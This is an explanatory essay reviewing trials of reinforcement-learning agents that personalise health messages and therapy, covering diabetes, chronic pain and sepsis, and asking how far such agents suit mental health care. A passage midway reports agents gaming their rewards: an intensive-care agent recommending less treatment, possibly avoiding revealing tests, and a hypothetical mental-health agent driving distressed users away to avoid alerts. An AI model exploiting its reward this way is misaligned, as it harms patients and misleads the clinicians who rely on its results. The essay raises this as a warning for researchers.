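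Still, this agent clearly came to send some messages more often than others, which the one in StayWell did not. It sent texts about the benefits of walking on 37% of occasions, compared with 25% in the random group, and left out the encouragement on only 9%, compared with 24%. The two trials shared several researchers and a messaging platform, which makes them useful to compare. DIAMANTE ran nearly three times as long and counted steps automatically. Its agent also used age, gender and starting depression score, which help only a model that learns across people. But because the agent skipped fewer texts, its group received more of them than the random group did, and part of any benefit may have come from the extra messages rather than better choices.

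Aguilera and colleagues chose walking because physical activity improves blood sugar control and eases depression. They don't report depression scores or blood sugar after the programme, so we can't tell whether either improved. Even the rise in steps is a little uncertain, since participants had no instructions about when to carry their phones. Someone who starts carrying their phone more often will record more steps without walking any further.

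### Messages about taking medication

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial of daily texts that encouraged people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. The trial randomly assigned 60 patients at a Boston hospital to receive these texts for six months or to receive none. Everyone received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. A contextual bandit decided, for example, whether the day's text should mention the patient's family, report how many days they had taken their tablets that week, or stress the benefits of the medicine rather than the dangers of skipping it. The reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken, according to the bottles.

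On average, patients took 74.3% of their doses with the texts and 67.7% without. The 95% interval for that 6.6-point gap is roughly −9 to 22, so on its own the gap could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, Lauffenburger and colleagues put the benefit at 13.6 points (1.7 to 27.1, p = 0.047). Such adjustment is legitimate, but here it doubled the estimate in a trial of 60 people, so someone should repeat the trial. The team had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but the actual figure was about 30. With that much variation, a trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit.

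The comparison group received no texts about medication, so the trial can't separate the effect of the agent's learning from the effect of reminders. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a comparison with ordinary texts. Over the six months, the agent moved from texts about the dangers of skipping tablets to texts about the benefits of taking them, but this doesn't show that it had found better messages. Patients took more of their tablets on days with warnings (81%) than on days with positive texts (76%), but the agent chose who got which, so these averages don't show which kind worked better.

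The paper covers only adherence and gives no end-of-trial results for blood sugar or depression. REINFORCE has an advantage over mood-based programmes because earlier drug trials showed that these tablets lower blood sugar. If the texts lead people to take more tablets, there is good reason to expect some benefit.

### Shorter therapy for chronic pain

The trial with the most meaningful outcome was of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic back pain. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which involved 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, nearly nine in ten of them men. The comparison group was offered the standard treatment of ten 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. Patients in the other group answered daily automated calls, and each week the agent used their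 answers to recommend a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session or a recorded message from the therapist.

In the plan published before the trial, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), the reward was each patient's daily step count, measured by pedometer. The agent would also take account of how much patients practised the skills they had learned and how well they were managing, and learn from both the patient's own progress and that of similar patients. In simulations, the planned system achieved 93% of the usual improvement in walking with 44% of the therapist's time. The simulations assumed that anyone helped by a recorded message would also be helped by a longer session.

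The main outcome was a questionnaire on how much back pain limits everyday activities. According to Psychiatric News (2022), outcomes with the agent were noninferior to standard therapy, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and therapists spent less time. Healio (2022) reports that after six months, twice as many people in the agent's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability and pain intensity.

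The trial is evidence that a programme with a learning agent can deliver good care, but it doesn't show that the learning mattered, because the comparison was with ten full sessions. Perhaps many patients need only a few long sessions, and a therapist who shortened them after two good weeks in a row would have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare the agent with such a rule, or with sessions of randomly chosen length. The outcomes listed in the trial's summary are disability, pain intensity and how much pain interferes with life, not depression.

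Piette (2023) reports that a related programme, for people prescribed opioid painkillers, learned which types of session most reduced risky use of the drugs while saving counsellors' time. Patients reported their own use, so some of the apparent improvement could be a change in what they were willing to admit.

Two of the three main trials found an improvement in the behaviour that the agent was rewarded for. Only the pain trial reported a lasting outcome that matters to patients, and none showed that depression improved.

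### Choosing a message or writing one

All three agents chose from a fixed menu, but a language model can write a new message each time. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a four-week study of messages about physical activity. The 54 active participants were mostly university students, with an average age of 22. Each day, they answered short questions about mood and stress and wrote a few lines about what was going on in their lives. The app then picked one of five methods at random to produce a reply, which participants rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

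| Who chose the technique | Who worded the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Psychologists, in advance | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Psychologists, in advance | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model that saw earlier messages and ratings | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The techniques were prompts to track one's activity, descriptions of the benefits of exercise, warnings about inactivity, and comparisons with other people. Letting a bandit choose between them made no detectable difference, whether psychologists or a language model wrote the message. Using a language model to write the message raised ratings by about a point, or more than 0.8 standard deviations. An agent could usually detect a difference that large after trying each option about twice, but detecting realistic differences between StayWell's tips would take well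 over 100 tries.

Interviews with nine participants suggest why. The messages were prewritten, so they didn't address what people had just said, and someone who had described the death of a close relative felt ignored when they got a generic reply. This also makes the comparison somewhat biased against the bandit, because the app had invited people to write about their lives before sending them these messages.

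The ratings of the techniques are confounded in a way that also makes patient records misleading. Messages about the benefits of exercise scored 0.52 points higher than prompts to track activity. But when the language model could choose the technique, it wrote about the benefits of exercise in 60% to 70% of its messages, and its messages scored well whatever the technique. The advantage fell to 0.23 points after Hofer and colleagues adjusted for the method that produced each message.

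The study shows that wording can matter far more to users than the choice of technique. It doesn't show that anyone exercised more, because it measured users' approval, which is a flawed reward. For example, users might give a 5 to a message that sympathises with them about a bad day and excuses them from a walk.

### Differences of degree and of kind

The next table compares these fields with intensive care, where researchers have trained many agents to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

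| | Diabetes messages | Chronic pain therapy | Sepsis in intensive care | Mental health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Steps and doses the next day; blood sugar over months | Steps daily; disability after three to six months | Organ function in hours; survival in days or weeks | Mood the same day; drug response in weeks; lasting recovery in months |
| Measurement | Phones and pill bottles | Pedometers, plus patients' reports of pain and disability | Blood tests, vital signs and deaths | Mostly patients' own reports |
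| Missing data | Phone or app not transmitting | Unanswered calls | Tests that staff did not order | Unanswered prompts, possibly because the person feels worse |
| Variation between patients | Large in behaviour; uncertain in which message works best | Some improve after one or two sessions, others need many | Large in severity, which records capture only partly | Large in symptoms and prognosis; uncertain in which treatment works best |
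| Safety of exploration | Usually safe | Fairly safe if patients can return to full sessions | Rarely acceptable | Usually safe for prewritten tips; risky for drugs and in a crisis |
| Agreement on the goal | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong: survival comes first | Weaker, and illness can change what the patient wants |

Delay, noise and variation between patients occur in all kinds of care and differ only in degree. Blood sugar control takes months to assess, and people in REINFORCE varied far more than the researchers expected. Missing data is also common to all kinds of care, and DIAMANTE lacked step counts for an average of 20 days per person. Who causes the gaps varies, though. In intensive care, staff decide what to measure and tend to watch the sickest patients most closely, while in a texting programme the patient decides whether to answer.

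Agents in intensive care also learn from misleading records and exploit badly designed rewards. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that was penalised for high scores on a scale of organ failure. It recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severe cases of sepsis. In the records, doctors had treated such patients aggressively, and the patients had scored badly because they were so ill. Hardly any had gone without treatment, so the agent couldn't learn that withholding it would have been worse. Riachi and colleagues also warn that an agent allowed to order tests might avoid blood tests that could reveal a worsening infection, since bad results would lower its reward. A mental health agent that drives distressed people away to avoid alerts would be exploiting its reward in the same way.

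Two differences look more fundamental. One is that in mental health care, the person's judgement is often both what treatment changes and what is used to measure the change. A sepsis drug can't change what counts as being alive, and a text message about tablets can't make a pill bottle's sensor record an opening that didn't happen.

The other difference is that mental illness can alter the patient's goals, as anorexia and mania can, yet a programme that ignored those goals would be treating people against their will. Doctors treating sepsis, by contrast, seldom disagree about whether the patient should survive, though they may disagree about how much fluid to give.

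Neither difference separates mental health neatly from the rest of medicine. Only patients can report their chronic pain, and therapy for it deliberately changes how they think about it. Dementia and delirium can alter what patients want. And mental health services can count hospital admissions, missed appointments and days at work without asking anyone how they feel. A more useful distinction is whether someone can check the result without relying on the judgement that the treatment may have changed. This is possible less often for decisions about mental health than for decisions about diabetes or sepsis.

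### The case that mental health is easier

There is a good argument that mental health care is easier for these agents than other kinds of care. A texting programme can randomise hundreds of people every morning, which avoids the confounding in intensive care records, and it can correct a bad choice the next day. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* contrasts studies of medical treatment, which tend to have clinically meaningful outcomes, with digital programmes, which have the experimental variation that treatment studies lack.

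This argument is right for questions about immediate effects. Researchers can find out within weeks whether an afternoon text gets more replies than a morning one, and they can do so more reliably than anyone can learn from old records how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis.

But low-risk messages tend to have small effects, and frequent contact makes up for this only if each contact provides useful information about the outcome that matters. Survival after sepsis is a clear result, even though it is observed only once per patient, whereas sixty mood ratings are a much weaker guide to recovery from depression. Mental health messaging therefore allows better experiments, but they measure a less informative outcome. To combine the strengths of both fields, a programme would need actions that are safe to randomise and an outcome that the service already knows is worth achieving.

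### Decisions an agent could learn to make

Appointment reminders are probably the best candidate. The clinic knows within days whether each person came, including people who never answer a text, and varying the time or wording of a reminder carries little risk. Suppose 70% of people come to their appointment with one version of a reminder and 75% with another. A service would need about 1,250 appointments with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 appointments a week, each with a different person, that would take about three months. The reward should count only sessions that the patient and therapist have agreed on, so that the agent can't increase it by prolonging therapy.

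Reminders to take medication are close to other kinds of care, at least for someone who is well on a drug such as lithium and wants to stay on it. REINFORCE provides a model for such a programme. *The Evidence Ladder* points out that the main danger is rewarding adherence without measuring whether the treatment is helping. Someone who stops their tablets because of severe side effects needs a doctor rather than a more persuasive text. A rule that the agent can't change should therefore send reports of side effects to a clinician and suspend the reminders.

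The pain trial suggests a more ambitious use, in which an agent decides how much of a therapist's time each person with depression needs. The options differ enough for their effects to be detected, and the therapist time saved is easy to measure. A weekly symptom questionnaire could serve as the reward, though error in the scores would make it risky to shorten anyone's sessions after one good week. A missed questionnaire is a bigger danger, because the agent might treat it as a sign of recovery. A therapist should phone anyone who misses one, both to protect the patient and to fill the gap in the data. Before adopting the agent, a service should test it against a simple rule for shortening sessions, with symptoms assessed by an interviewer who doesn't know which group the patient is in.

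Prompts to walk are a weaker candidate. Phones count steps easily, and exercise helps many people with depression, but nobody has shown that the modest increase in steps in DIAMANTE is enough to relieve symptoms. A larger trial that measured depression at the end could test this.

In all four cases the agent helps deliver a treatment that other research supports, and doesn't have to discover what relieves mental illness. An agent that chooses daily tips and is rewarded by mood ratings has a harder task and worse information. Choosing a sequence of antidepressants has a better measure of success, remission, but there are too few decisions per patient and too much at stake for live trial and error, so it should be studied in randomised trials planned by researchers. Open-ended conversation fails more of the conditions than either, because the agent can say almost anything and may influence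 the person who judges it. Clinicians should continue to make the decisions about anyone in immediate danger.
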